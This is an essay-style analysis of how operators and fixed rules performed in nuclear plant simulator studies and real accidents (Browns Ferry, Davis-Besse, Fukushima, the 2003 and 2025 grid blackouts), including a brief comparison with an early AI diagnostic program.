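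At first the leak was easy to mistake for harmless cooling. Pressure and water level in the pressuriser fell, as they also do when the water in the circuit cools and shrinks, and the crews were cooling it on purpose. Later the pressure kept falling while the level rose, which cooling cannot explain. Steam was escaping from the top of the pressuriser, and a steam bubble growing in the reactor vessel was pushing water up into the pressuriser.

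At the first plant, where feedwater never came back, five of the eight crews worked out that steam was escaping from the pressuriser. Four of them shut the block valve, a second valve on the same line. The fifth left it open because the supervising operator feared that it might not open again once shut. One crew traced the rising level to the relief valve in about four minutes and shut the block valve before the discharge tank burst. Another crew saw the same readings, watched the tank burst and wondered whether a seal had failed, but never connected the symptoms.

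Crews also had to decide whether to start safety injection (SI), which pumps cooling water into the reactor circuit. An earlier step in the procedure called for blocking its automatic start, with the caution that "manual SI actuation may be required if conditions degrade". Starting it would restore the reactor circuit but could delay the recovery of feedwater, so crews had to choose between two safety goals.

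Most crews did not realise that the choice was theirs. Six discussed starting injection or going directly to feed and bleed. Five decided against it, four because they could find no procedure that called for it. The sixth was in favour but waited to hear from its technical adviser. No one mentioned the caution in these discussions, although half the crews had read it aloud.

At the debriefing, six of the eight crews said that they could not act on the state of the reactor circuit until the plant met an explicit criterion, such as a reading of 40 per cent for the water level in the reactor vessel. The reading fell below 90 per cent in at least four runs, and to 76 per cent in one. The researchers stopped every run well before it reached 40 per cent, so nobody knows whether the crews would have waited that long.

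One supervising operator did weigh the goals against each other. He checked that the core still had cooling, told his crew "We have a problem but it is not yet critical", asked whether anyone disagreed, and then put feedwater first. His judgement was defensible, though he had also concluded that the procedure required him to stay where he was.

"Degrade" leaves the same kind of gap as an instruction to move on if the flow is "adequate". At the second plant, nine of ten crews read the caution aloud, and two referred to it when they considered injection. Some crews there thought a pressuriser level below 17 per cent was degraded enough to raise the question of injection. The hesitation at the first plant may therefore reflect what its operators thought they were allowed to do more than how well they could reason. This matters for premise 5, which requires that people on duty have the authority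 to use their judgement.

### Steps that would have undone the recovery

Crews at the second plant restored feedwater through the condensate system, which normally supplies the main feedwater pumps. The procedures then returned them to the instructions they had been following before the feedwater failed. These were written for the normal arrangement of pumps and valves, and one step required crews to close the valves the restored water was now flowing through. All eight crews that reached the step left the valves open, and one supervising operator said, "We opened them intentionally, I am not going to close them again."

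The right response to a later step was less obvious. The step called for safety injection if pressuriser pressure was below a set value, as it was for all seven crews that got there. Injection could have made them lose feedwater again. All seven skipped the step because they attributed the low pressure to cooling they had caused themselves. Five were right, but in the other two cases the relief valve was still leaking, and the crew would have done better to follow the step as written.

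One of those two crews started injection later, when the plant met another written criterion. The other had not found the leak when the run ended, but that crew was unusual because everyone except the supervising operator knew the scenario, and they were feeding him readings. Following a written criterion for low water level also led one crew to start an injection it did not need, after it had already stopped its leak.

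Crews that skipped the step usually looked for other signs of a leak first, asked what injection would do and got the shift supervisor's approval. One supervising operator agreed with his technical adviser that injection would do no good, but added that "by the letter of the law I don't want to get in trouble here". Agreement within the crew was a weak safeguard, however. In one of the two crews with a live leak, the shift supervisor said that the low pressure was not due to a leak.

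Understanding the plant also helped crews follow the rules correctly. In the feedwater scenarios, three crews missed an instruction to change procedures. Each noticed the mistake within two steps, when the wrong procedure required them to confirm an automatic action that they knew had not occurred and was not needed.

### How often the crews went wrong

Roth and colleagues reported that most crews performed well and that about 10 per cent had difficulty, or roughly one crew in each scenario. Their more detailed counts look worse. The table shows how many crews reached the diagnosis each scenario required.

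| Scenario | Crews that faced the problem | Diagnosis needed | Crews that made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak with no instructions | 11 | One cause for the symptoms in both buildings | 8 |
| Procedure out of reach | 9 | Second leak traced to the heat exchanger | 5, one of them told by an instructor |
| Feedwater not recovered | 8 | Steam escaping from the pressuriser | 5 |
| Feedwater recovered | 7 | Relief valve leaking | 5 |

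The last row leaves out three crews that shut the block valve as soon as they had closed the relief valve, so they never had a leak to find. On these counts, 12 of 35 crews, about a third, missed the diagnosis. The standard is strict, since a crew could isolate the right equipment without knowing exactly what was wrong with it. Still, the study's 10 per cent figure alone would give too favourable an idea of human diagnosis.

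Later simulator experiments at Halden, a research centre in Norway, also found that misleading signs greatly slow crews down. The International HRA Empirical Study tested methods of human reliability analysis, which estimate how likely people are to fail at a task. Fourteen crews faced easy and hard versions of an emergency in which a steam-generator tube burst. In the hard version, a steam pipe broke first, and the radiation readings that normally indicate a burst tube were missing. One crew missed the time limit for isolating the damaged steam generator in the easy version, and seven missed it in the hard version.

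The Halden researchers also simulated a relief valve that stayed partly open. For seven crews the indicator wrongly read closed, and none of them shut the block valve within the few minutes allowed. For the other seven it correctly read open, and all of them shut the block valve in time. The crews that missed the limit may still have found the fault, but the contrast clearly shows that, with this kind of fault, crews do not notice in time that an instrument is wrong.

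How a crew organised itself also made a difference. In the two leak scenarios of 1994, some crews split up, with one group looking for the leak while the other continued the procedure. These crews reached the procedure for cooling the plant down in 33 minutes on average, compared with 52 minutes for crews that switched between the two jobs. In the scenario with no instructions for finding the leak, three crews replaced an implausible first explanation with a better one, and each time the better one came from someone who had not proposed the first. Crews that did badly also scored lower on communication and coordination, but one researcher gave all the scores, and she already knew how each crew had done because she had transcribed the tapes.

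### How novel the emergencies were

The researchers deliberately built these mismatches into the scenarios, and in one they adjusted the timing so that crews would miss the right procedure. The study can therefore show what crews do when procedures do not fit, but not how often that happens in real plants. Roth and colleagues argued from actual incidents that similar situations arise.

These emergencies were also only partly novel. The second plant had a procedure for the kind of leak that its crews struggled to find, and the guidance behind the emergency procedures included a warning that operators might have to use judgement to avoid undoing a recovery. Much of what went wrong had been foreseen, but not in a form that the crew could use at the right moment. The simulators also modelled only known physics, and crews might do worse in an emergency that nobody had imagined.

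The crews were told that they would face challenging scenarios for a research project, that cameras would record them and that nobody was evaluating them. They had reason to expect something odd, which probably made them more alert than a crew on an ordinary night shift, and nothing they did could hurt anyone. But they also knew that the research was for the NRC, their regulator, which may have made some of them more reluctant to depart from the written steps.

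Scoring the diagnoses was sometimes difficult. In the first leak scenario, the researchers intended the water to come through two isolation valves, but most crews favoured the failed check valves as the explanation. The instructors thought this at least as plausible, and sometimes ended the leak when a crew acted on it. The researchers accepted both answers.

The most serious gap in the evidence for human judgement is that no crew followed the procedures by rote for comparison. Roth and colleagues acknowledged that following them by rote would eventually have led to actions that prevented severe core damage in all these scenarios. By then the plant would have been in a much worse state, with a large amount of reactor coolant lost in the leak scenarios and the reactor vessel reading below 40 per cent in one of the others. The crews' judgement gained time and a wider margin of safety, which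 is valuable, but these scenarios do not support the stronger claim that people saved the core when the rules had no answer.

### A comparison with an AI program

The same line of research produced an early comparison between human crews and an AI system. *Cognitive Environment Simulation*, by Woods, Roth and Pople, described a program called CES that simulated how operators interpret an emergency and decide what to do. CES was meant to help risk analysts find situations that would mislead people, including those in which an operator switches off several safety systems because of a wrong idea. It was not meant to run a plant. It grew out of work on medical diagnosis and could reason about several faults at once while the situation was changing.

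Before the 1994 study, researchers gave CES and human crews two versions of the leak into the heat removal system. The program and the crews used the same evidence and similar lines of reasoning, but CES detected disturbances sooner and traced their consequences more thoroughly. So even in 1992, a program could outperform people at part of the task that advocates of human judgement reserve for people.

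The human side of the comparison was weak. One crew ran each version, and each crew had two training instructors instead of the usual three to five operators. The instructors also had to work through the emergency procedures and did most of their diagnosing when the steps left them time, whereas CES could diagnose without interruption. Some of CES's lead may have come from the lack of interruptions rather than better reasoning. The faster progress of the crews that split up suggests that operators would also benefit from uninterrupted time to diagnose.

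Woods and colleagues limited CES to the use of rules and reasoning about the plant "up to the point of creative problem solving". It modelled what operators intend to do, not whether they carry it out correctly. Roth and colleagues reported that an attempt to improve how the program used emergency procedures produced no complete runs in the time available, and the project turned to studying crews instead. The comparison therefore covers finding a fault, but not deciding when to depart from a written step, which gave the 1994 crews much of their trouble.

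## Accidents in which operators improvised beyond the procedures

The crews in the simulator study by Roth and colleagues never had to leave the control room. Crews faced harder conditions in three real emergencies. In each, equipment the crew should have been able to rely on had failed, and much of the recovery took place in pump rooms, in smoke or on open ground between buildings. Engineers study these cases partly because the improvisation succeeded, so the cases are evidence that people can improvise a recovery, but they can't be used to estimate how often people succeed.

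### Browns Ferry: cooling a reactor with the wrong pumps

On 22 March 1975, Units 1 and 2 of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were running at full power. Both are boiling-water reactors, in which water boils in the reactor vessel and the steam goes straight to the turbine. At 12:20 pm, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to foam around the cables in the room below the control room. In that room, the control cables of both reactors separate and run to the reactor buildings.

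In *The Fire at the Brown's Ferry Nuclear Power Station*, Comey (1976) describes what followed. The article, published by the environmental group Friends of the Earth, is openly critical of the plant, but Comey quotes at length from the operators' statements and from the investigations by the NRC and the plant's owner, TVA.

At 12:40 the Unit 1 operator noticed that all the emergency cooling pumps had started. He stopped the ones he judged unnecessary, and they started again. The fire was damaging the control cables, so the automation was responding to signals that did not reflect the state of the reactor. Lights on the panels brightened, dimmed and went out, and smoke came from under one of them. The crew let the reactor run until 12:51, then shut it down.

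Four minutes later the emergency systems began to lose power. Unit 1 lost its normal feedwater, all its emergency cooling and most of its instruments. Lochbaum (2016) writes in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* that a common cause can defeat multiple barriers. Here the cause was a fire among cables that served both the safety systems and their backups.

One pump still delivered water to the reactor. It normally supplied the mechanism that moves the control rods, and it could push a small flow into the vessel even at full pressure. The operator turned it up as far as it would go, but by about 1:30 he knew that it could not replace the water as fast as it boiled away.

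The plant also had *condensate booster pumps*, which are part of the ordinary water supply and have no emergency role. They were still working, but they could push water into the reactor only if its pressure was below about 350 pounds per square inch, and it was at 1,020. The crew therefore opened relief valves by remote control to release steam until the pressure was low enough. Releasing steam used up water in the reactor, and the level fell from its normal 200 inches above the core to 48 inches before the booster pump began to raise it. What is Nuclear's *The Browns Ferry Fire* puts the lowest level at 43 inches, with about 240 gallons boiling away every minute and roughly an hour left before the core would have been uncovered.

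The crew used explicit engineering reasoning. Boiling-water reactors have emergency systems that also lower the pressure so that low-pressure pumps can work. The crew kept that strategy and found a different pump for it. This is much like the reasoning Rasmussen described, in which people move from a failed part up to its purpose and then down to a substitute. Anyone could have written down the pump's pressure limit and the route of its pipes. If tacit skill played a part, it was in thinking of the right pump as smoke filled the room.

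Luck played a larger part, because four relief valves still responded to the controls and the fire had spared the booster pump's power supply. At about 6 pm the crew lost control of those four valves too, and the pressure rose until the booster pump could no longer inject. That left the crew with only the one small pump. They regained the valves at 9:50 pm, and the pressure was low enough for the booster pump again at about 10:20 pm. It helped that the fuel was by then giving off much less heat than at lunchtime.

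The crew could also have supplied Unit 1 with water from Unit 2's control-rod pump by opening a series of valves, but according to Comey the operators did not know this at the time.

Work outside the control room was less successful than the improvisation inside it. Men went into the reactor building to set valves by hand for the system that removes heat after shutdown. Their tanks held 18 minutes of air, which was not enough to reach the valves and get out, and they gave up after three attempts. Meanwhile the fire burned on because the plant superintendent wrongly held to a rule against using water on it. The fire chief of the nearby town of Athens had recommended water all afternoon, since carbon dioxide and dry chemicals could not cool the hot cables. The superintendent agreed at around 6 pm, and his men put the fire out in about 20 minutes.

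Comey writes that Unit 1 reached normal shutdown at 4:00 the next morning, while an NRC sequence of events lists normal shutdown cooling as starting at 9:10. On either timing, people kept the core covered through the night after the systems designed to do so had failed. Of the three cases, this one best supports the strong claim about human judgement.

### Davis-Besse: a wrong button and a recovery by hand

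A much worse version of the pump example occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio early on 9 June 1985. The NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) is unusually reliable for an accident report because a team began work within days, interviewed everyone on the shift, and checked their recollections against automatic records, some accurate to five thousandths of a second.

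At 1:35 am one of the two main feedwater pumps stopped. Thirty seconds later the protection system shut the reactor down, as it should. Then a false signal closed the valves on both main steam lines. The other main pump ran on steam, so it slowed down, and by about 1:40 it was delivering nothing. That left the auxiliary feedwater system, which had two more steam-driven pumps. A control system starts these pumps when the water in a steam generator gets low.

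An operator saw the levels falling and decided to start the auxiliary system by hand before the automation did. His supervisor agreed, and operators learned to do this in training. The buttons were at knee height on a panel behind the main console, in two columns of five. He needed the fourth button in each column but pressed the top one. This signalled a broken steam pipe at both steam generators, and the control system responded as designed by cutting off feedwater to both.

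The NRC's log shows that one channel of the control system detected low water and responded four seconds before the operator pressed the buttons. The other did so five seconds after he pressed them, so acting by hand could have saved only about five seconds. The second channel's response came too late because the false pressure signal took priority.

The operator had never used these buttons, and the simulator he trained on did not include them. The plant's owner, Toledo Edison, had foreseen this part of the emergency. It had told the NRC in January that the panel needed improving because a mistake there could block the feedwater, and it planned to change the panel late the following year.

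The shift supervisor corrected the mistake within about a minute, and it would have done little harm if the rest of the equipment had worked. But two valves that should have reopened stayed shut, and both auxiliary pumps had stopped because their turbines ran too fast. By 1:44 the crew had tried everything it could do from the control room.

### Keys, fuses and a valve wrench

The remaining work was three floors down, behind locks. Two equipment operators ran to the pump room, breaking the plant's rule against running, and one threw the keys ahead to the other to save time at the padlocked hatch. Two more operators went to the stuck valves and had both open by 1:49:28.

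The assistant shift supervisor left his procedure book on the desk and went to start a different pump, the small startup feedwater pump. It had an electric motor, so it did not need steam, which the steam generators were running out of. Until January, operators could start it with a single switch in the control room. Staff had since closed four of its valves and removed its fuses, because a break in its piping could have damaged the auxiliary pumps in the same rooms. He had to visit four places in the plant to start it. This took him about four minutes, while other operators had needed 15 to 20 when they walked through the same job. Water reached a steam generator at 1:51:30.

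The two equipment operators in the pump room had only taken up the slack in the handwheels of the auxiliary pumps' steam valves, but they thought they had opened the valves. Steam at about 900 pounds per square inch was holding the valves shut, and neither man had done the job before, so they were afraid of breaking something by forcing it. A more experienced colleague arrived, fitted a valve wrench and opened the first valve. On the other pump he had to hold the trip mechanism in place while he turned the wrench, and the valve slammed shut twice before it stayed open. Good flow returned from one pump at 1:53:22 and from the other at 1:54:46. For the next two hours operators controlled one pump manually at the valve, following hand signals from a man outside the room who was in contact with the control room.

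This is the clearest example of tacit skill in the three accidents. The training coordinator maintained that the equipment operators had learned how to reset these valves, but they could not tell whether a valve was opening or merely turning, and a man with more practice could. In Collins's terms, the skill is mostly somatic, since it involved using a handwheel rather than diagnosing the plant. The NRC estimated that the lack of this skill caused a delay of about five minutes.

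Luck helped here too. At 1:51:18 a relief valve on the reactor circuit opened for the third time and failed to close properly. The indicator showed it as closed, as in the simulated emergencies. An acoustic monitor, installed after Three Mile Island, would have shown that the valve was open, but it was seven feet away and the operator did not look at it. Within about half a minute he shut the block valve as a precaution, though he thought something else was making the pressure fall. When he reopened the block valve two minutes later, the relief valve had closed by itself.

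### The decision to wait

Davis-Besse's emergency procedure for a total loss of feedwater required the crew to start feed and bleed once both steam generators were dry. A generator counted as dry if its pressure was below 960 pounds per square inch and falling, or if its water level was below eight inches. Both generators met this criterion at 1:48:51.

The shift supervisor did not start feed and bleed, although one of his operators suggested it twice and the operations superintendent told him by telephone to prepare for it if no auxiliary pump was delivering water within a minute. He later explained to the NRC team that "it's a pretty drastic step" and that he wanted to wait until the procedure required it. Feed and bleed would have released radioactive water into the containment and kept the plant shut for days of cleaning. He also believed his people were about to get the feedwater back.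 They restored it two minutes and 39 seconds after the plant had met the procedure's condition for starting feed and bleed.

He did not know that he was overriding a rule, so he cannot be credited with a wise decision to do so. The level gauge ran from 0 to 250 inches, so nobody could read eight inches on it reliably. The control room had no recorder to show whether the pressure was falling. A computer display should have given the crew both trends, but both its channels were out of order, and its reputation was so poor that operators did not depend on it.

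He also had less reason to trust the auxiliary pumps than he knew, because the men working on them were turning handwheels that had no effect. The small electric pump delivered the first water.

How much risk he was taking depends on that electric startup pump. In 1981 Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, calculated that the core would begin to uncover about 37 minutes after the loss of feedwater if nobody did anything. Managers and operators believed they had 30 minutes. In the calculations, action at 30 minutes could save the core, but every successful case included the startup pump, and feed and bleed without it failed. The calculations assumed full power and a loss of outside electricity, so the real margin was wider. Even so, the supervisor's choice looks reasonable mainly because his assistant had gone to get the pump running, which made it safe to wait. If the fuses had not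 been available, the same decision could have been disastrous.

Davis-Besse therefore gives only moderate support to premise 4, the claim that experienced people can work out a good response. The operators ended the emergency in about half an hour, despite twelve equipment malfunctions, and the plant suffered no major damage. But a crew that followed the procedure exactly would have begun feed and bleed early enough, at about 1:49, and would probably have kept the core safe while contaminating a building. The operators' improvisation avoided that contamination. One of them had also helped to cause the emergency by acting before the automation, which was about to respond correctly.

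### Fukushima Daini: nine kilometres of cable

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 struck two Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) nuclear plants. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi. At Fukushima Daini, about 12 kilometres to the south, an outside power line survived, so the control rooms kept their instruments. But *Nuclear Emergency Management System reflecting Lessons Learned at Fukushima Daini NPS* describes how three of Daini's four reactors lost every means of passing their heat to the sea. INPO (2012), the American nuclear industry's safety institute, reviewed both events at TEPCO's request and called the one at Daini similar but less consequential.

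The crews could still get water into the reactors by alternative routes, which Japanese utilities had prepared for severe accidents some years before, but they could not remove the heat. It collected in the large pools of water that condense steam from the reactors, and by about six in the morning of 12 March the pools of Units 1, 2 and 4 had reached 100°C. The staff had to restore seawater cooling before the pressure in the containments rose too far. Motors were flooded, switchgear was dead, and no procedure covered repairs on that scale.

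Unit 3 still had a working cooling system. The site superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, rejected a plan that would have put extra load on it. *The Heroic Mission to Save Fukushima Daini* quotes him as saying that they had to protect the system "at all cost". He told his staff to bring power from a waste-processing building about 800 metres away.

At Daini, 200 staff and contractors laid nine kilometres of the cable around buildings and debris in 30 hours, finishing late on 13 March. The cable was five centimetres thick and weighed about five kilograms per metre. A crew of 20 with construction equipment would normally need a month. The plant could not wait that long, although the faster approach probably took more labour in total.

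Engineers first gave priority to restoring Unit 2, then switched to Unit 1 when its containment pressure began to rise faster. They were extrapolating from a few readings and could not be sure which reactor would reach its limit first or whether the repaired pumps would run. According to *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter*, new motors for the seawater pumps came from a Toshiba factory and from Kashiwazaki, where TEPCO has another plant. All the reactors were in cold shutdown within four days.

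Almost all the thinking at Daini was explicit. Engineers compared rising pressures, worked out which pumps each reactor needed, measured routes and ordered parts. Joining heavy power cables took skill that electricians learn by doing, but the staff succeeded mostly by organising a great deal of hard physical work and changing the plan when the readings changed. One power line survived by luck, and without it the engineers would have had few readings to plan with. Staff had prepared to vent the containments, so the cables may have prevented a release of radioactive steam rather than a meltdown.

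### Knowledge, sensors, authority and hands

People often cite these accidents as evidence that an AI system would have failed where the crews succeeded. To judge that claim, we need to know what a program in the control room would have lacked.

The accidents do not show that the knowledge needed to improvise was beyond a machine. At Browns Ferry, the booster pump's pressure limit was in the plant's documents, and so presumably was the connection to Unit 2's pump that the operators missed. A program that could search the piping drawings for every route from a working pump to the reactor might have found both. Tests would have to establish whether current systems can do this reliably.

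The cases conflict on whether a program would have had better information than the operators. At Browns Ferry, the fire that disabled the pumps also destroyed the instruments. Unit 1's process computer failed at 1:21 pm, and Unit 2's was already down for reprogramming. Any program that depended on those instruments would have lost its data within the hour. The operators lost some of their readings too, but they could send somebody to look until smoke stopped them. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the plant's recorders captured the moment when the steam generators went dry, but the supervisor could not read it from his gauges. A simple program with access to that data could have alerted him.

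An automatic system's authority to act is hardest to assess, because someone has to grant it. At Davis-Besse, a controller programmed to follow the written test would have contaminated the containment less than three minutes before the feedwater came back. Many owners would not let software take that step without human approval, and the plant's own supervisor hesitated over it. At Daini, a program could have ranked the reactors by urgency, but Masuda also had to persuade hundreds of people to haul cable for 30 hours after an earthquake, while the news from Daiichi got worse.

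The most obvious limitation of an AI system in these accidents is that it could not have done the physical work. Remote control would not have solved this, since the stuck valves at Davis-Besse were remotely controlled and somebody still had to go and open them. But the need for physical work is not an argument for human judgement. The shift supervisor sent others to open the valves, and with a program advising him, he might have sent the experienced operator first. These accidents are strong evidence for keeping trained people on site, but much weaker evidence about who or what should plan the response.

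### How improvisations became procedures

Procedure writers can reply to all three stories that once someone has invented an improvisation, it can be written into the procedures. Twelve days after the Browns Ferry fire, the NRC's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975) told the operators of every licensed power reactor to review their emergency procedures. These had to include alternative ways of shutting down and cooling the plant if the normal and preferred systems were lost "for any reason", the range of paths for supplying water, and the minimum information that operators would need. The bulletin also told them to recognise that an intense fire might need water even if it involved electrical equipment, as the Athens fire chief had argued.

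Permanent rules did not take effect until almost six years after the Browns Ferry fire. In *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (1976), an NRC review group, Collins, Levine and colleagues, admitted that many things had become evident only since the fire, and made more than 50 recommendations. Binding fire regulations followed in November 1980 and took effect in February 1981, as the NRC's *Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) records.

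The bulletin's phrase "for any reason" names no cause, so the request covered more than cable fires. The NRC asked for a list of ways to get water into a reactor, which would also serve in a flood or an earthquake. Much of what had looked like human ingenuity turned out to be what the sociologist Collins calls relational knowledge, which people could write down once they had a reason to.

Davis-Besse shows a weakness in this reply. By 1985 the plant had a modern symptom-based procedure that included feed and bleed, and the shift supervisor praised it. But the procedure depended on gauges that could not show whether the condition for starting feed and bleed had been met. A precaution against a broken pipe in the pump rooms had also disabled the pump that was most useful in the 1985 accident.

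The NRC team found that for events outside the design basis, operators' training and understanding were the key to success, and that detailed step-by-step procedures were not practical. But it also warned that operators elsewhere might hesitate to use feed and bleed, and asked for "precise and clear instructions" for such drastic steps. These findings are compatible if rules specify the few decisions that people are likely to put off and let the crew decide how to restore equipment. The NRC sent the findings to other plants in *Generic Letter No. 85-13*.

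After 2011, American plants began stocking equipment for the kind of work that crews had improvised. In March 2012 the NRC ordered them to prepare for an extreme natural event that cuts off normal power and cooling for a long time. Under the industry's programme, called FLEX, each plant keeps portable pumps, generators, hoses and cables, with standard connections for them, and two national depots hold more. A crew at one of these plants in Daini's position would now have much of the cable already cut and the connections already in place.

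*Nuclear Emergency Management System reflecting Lessons Learned at Fukushima Daini NPS* identifies strategic planning and logistics as the areas to improve, and recommends continuous planning that takes in new plant readings as they arrive. This is a rule for organising people when nobody knows the next step. Portable equipment makes such planning easier, but someone still has to decide which reactor gets the generator first, and people still have to drag the cable there.

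## Accidents in which fixed rules or operators' judgement did harm

At Browns Ferry, Davis-Besse and Fukushima Daini, people made up for equipment that had failed. In other accidents, automatic equipment worked as designed but made things worse, because its designers had not allowed for the situation. In still others, operators switched off equipment that was already responding correctly.

### How a heavily loaded line can look like a short circuit

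On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Trees and poor monitoring started it, and a common type of protection system helped it spread.

A *distance relay* disconnects a high-voltage line when there is a short circuit on it. The relay measures the voltage V at its end of the line and the current I flowing into the line, and divides one by the other:

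Z = V / I

Engineers call Z the apparent impedance and measure it in ohms. A short circuit makes the current rise and the voltage fall, so Z drops. Z is smaller when the short circuit is nearer, because less wire lies in between, so Z also indicates distance.

The relay has three zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80 per cent of the line and acts at once. Zone 2 reaches slightly past the far end and acts after a short delay. Zone 3 reaches well beyond the line and acts after one or two seconds, as a backup in case the equipment there fails to act.

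Suppose zone 3 disconnects the line if Z stays below 80 ohms. These round numbers are illustrative:

| Situation | Voltage (volts) | Current (amps) | Z (ohms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary load | 200,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Distant short circuit | 120,000 | 1,600 | 75 |
| Heavy load, normal voltage | 200,000 | 2,160 | 93 |
| Same heavy load, low voltage | 180,000 | 2,400 | 75 |

The heavy load is 432 megawatts in both cases. When the voltage falls by a tenth, the line must carry more current to deliver the same power, and both changes lower Z. Since Z = V²/P, where P is the power, a 10 per cent drop in voltage lowers Z by 19 per cent, from 93 ohms to 75. This is the same value as for the distant short circuit, so the relay disconnects a line that has no fault.

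Real relays also use the timing of the voltage and current waves to help distinguish load from short circuits. This timing helps less when a line carries a lot of *reactive power*, the part of the flow that moves back and forth between the grid's electric and magnetic fields without doing work.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how a relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line in Ohio although there was no short circuit. Three other major lines had already failed after touching trees, so Sammis-Star was carrying about 120 per cent of its rated current. The voltage at its Star end was 90.8 per cent of normal, and the reactive flow was almost ten times what it had been earlier in the day. Under these conditions the zone 3 relay disconnected the line at 16:05:57, as it was designed to do.

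Sammis-Star had been the last major route for power into northern Ohio from the south-east. Its load moved to other lines, whose relays used the same formula. These relays disconnected another thirteen important lines in less than five minutes. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units had shut down.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that these relays did not cause the blackout but greatly expanded and accelerated it. Without them, the overloaded lines might have lasted another 20 to 30 minutes before they heated and sagged enough to touch something, which could have given operators or other automatic equipment time to act. The weakness was known, since many regions had already stopped using zone 3 relays on their biggest lines.

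In New Brunswick, another fixed rule wrongly disconnected 380 megawatts of generation. The automatic scheme was designed to respond to the loss of the link with New England, and the power surge had produced similar signs although the link was intact.

### An hour in which people could have acted

The Ohio blackout supports premise 2, that fixed rules can supply the wrong action in a novel emergency, but not the claim that people would have done better. FirstEnergy, which ran the grid around Cleveland, had an hour between its first major line failure at 15:05 and the loss of the Sammis-Star line. According to the investigators' modelling, disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of customer demand in that hour would have averted the blackout, but FirstEnergy's operators did not try to do so.

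The operators had little information, because their alarm system had failed at 14:14 and they did not know that some of their lines were out. But one of them had already noticed low voltages and told a power plant at 13:22, "We're sagging all over the system. I need some help." The company also had a program that could calculate the effect of losing another line, but nobody used it that afternoon.

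FirstEnergy had no automatic equipment for disconnecting customers when the voltage fell. Such equipment might have stopped the overloads even after the Sammis-Star line was lost. Further east, automatic disconnection of customers helped keep most of New England supplied. So the relays needed a better rule alongside them, and once the cascade began, only automatic equipment could apply it fast enough.

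### Fukushima Daiichi: a safety circuit without power

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had two *emergency condensers*, also called isolation condensers. Steam from the reactor rises into tubes that run through a tank of cold water, condenses there and flows back to the reactor under gravity. A condenser needs no pump, but the valves on its pipes have to be open.

Those pipes could burst and let steam out of the reactor, so designers added a circuit that closed the valves when it detected an abnormally high flow. They also made the circuit *fail-safe*, meaning that an equipment fault would trigger the action they considered safer. If the circuit lost its control power, it signalled the valves to close, just as it would for a burst pipe.

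This makes sense if the circuit fails by itself while the plant has other ways to cool the reactor. On 11 March 2011 the tsunami flooded the batteries and switchgear, so the circuit lost power along with almost everything else. It sent the signal to shut the condensers when Unit 1 had no other working means of cooling.

The valves also needed electricity to move. Each condenser had two valves inside the containment, powered by alternating current, and two outside, powered by batteries. How far each valve closed depended on which supply failed first, and the two may have failed seconds apart. Investigators could not establish the exact positions of the inner valves. After the power failed, operators could not reopen the inner valves from the control room, and nobody could reach them to open them by hand.

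The circuit was only partly responsible. Both condensers had started automatically soon after the earthquake, and operators stopped them about ten minutes later because the reactor was cooling faster than the 55°C per hour that their procedure allowed. That limit protects the steel of the reactor vessel from stress. The crew then ran one condenser intermittently by opening and closing a single valve. They had closed the valve a few minutes before the power failed, so this condenser would have been off regardless of the circuit.

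For the next few hours the site's emergency managers believed the condenser was working. At about 18:18 some indicator lights came back on and showed the outer valves were closed. Operators opened them and saw steam, but it soon stopped. They closed one valve again because they feared the tank had run dry, though it still held water. Japan's government investigation committee found that nobody on the shift had operated a condenser before that day.

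An engineer with time to think could have worked out that a circuit without power was not evidence of a burst pipe. But the automation had already applied the rule, and nobody had the electrical power or access needed to reverse it. Judgement would have been most useful years earlier, when somebody could have asked what the circuit would do if the whole plant lost its batteries.

### The Iberian blackout: settings, trips and manual switches

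At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, identifies no single cause. Fixed settings, protection systems and operators' actions all contributed to a rapid rise in voltage.

Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the local voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded lines supply reactive power, so when a line's load falls, other equipment has to absorb more of it to keep the voltage steady.

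Many Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a *fixed power factor*, a setting that keeps reactive power in a constant ratio to the useful power the plant produces. Suppose a solar plant producing 100 megawatts absorbs 20 units of reactive power. If it cuts its output to 50 megawatts, it absorbs only 10. The voltage then rises both because the lines nearby carry less load and because the plant absorbs less reactive power. The plant keeps to the ratio whatever the voltage, even when the grid needs the opposite change in reactive power.

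In the half hour before the collapse, power was swinging back and forth across the grid. The Spanish and French operators followed their agreed protocol for damping such swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. This damped the swings but also raised the voltage, which was still within the permitted range. Low voltage during the swings had also led to the disconnection of some *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32, only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was connected.

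Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence that followed. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts, and because of the fixed ratio they absorbed less reactive power. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected itself because of high voltage, removing 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts in several provinces within the next two seconds. Each loss further reduced the absorption of reactive power and raised the voltage at the remaining plants. The grid lost more than 2,500 megawatts of generation in about 78 seconds.

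High-voltage protection prevents damage to the plant it serves, regardless of the effect on neighbouring plants. Spain's rules also left very little margin, because they let the main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts in some conditions but required some generators to stay connected only up to that voltage. Protection at some plants acted below the required voltage, and some acted instantly, with no delay to let a brief spike pass. In those cases the rule was set wrongly as well as being badly suited to the event.

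As generation disappeared, the frequency fell and the emergency system began to disconnect customers. According to Power Magazine, the system met its requirements but could not stop the collapse. Its designers had built it mainly for a shortage of generation, but the problem here was high voltage. Disconnecting customers restores the balance between supply and demand, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

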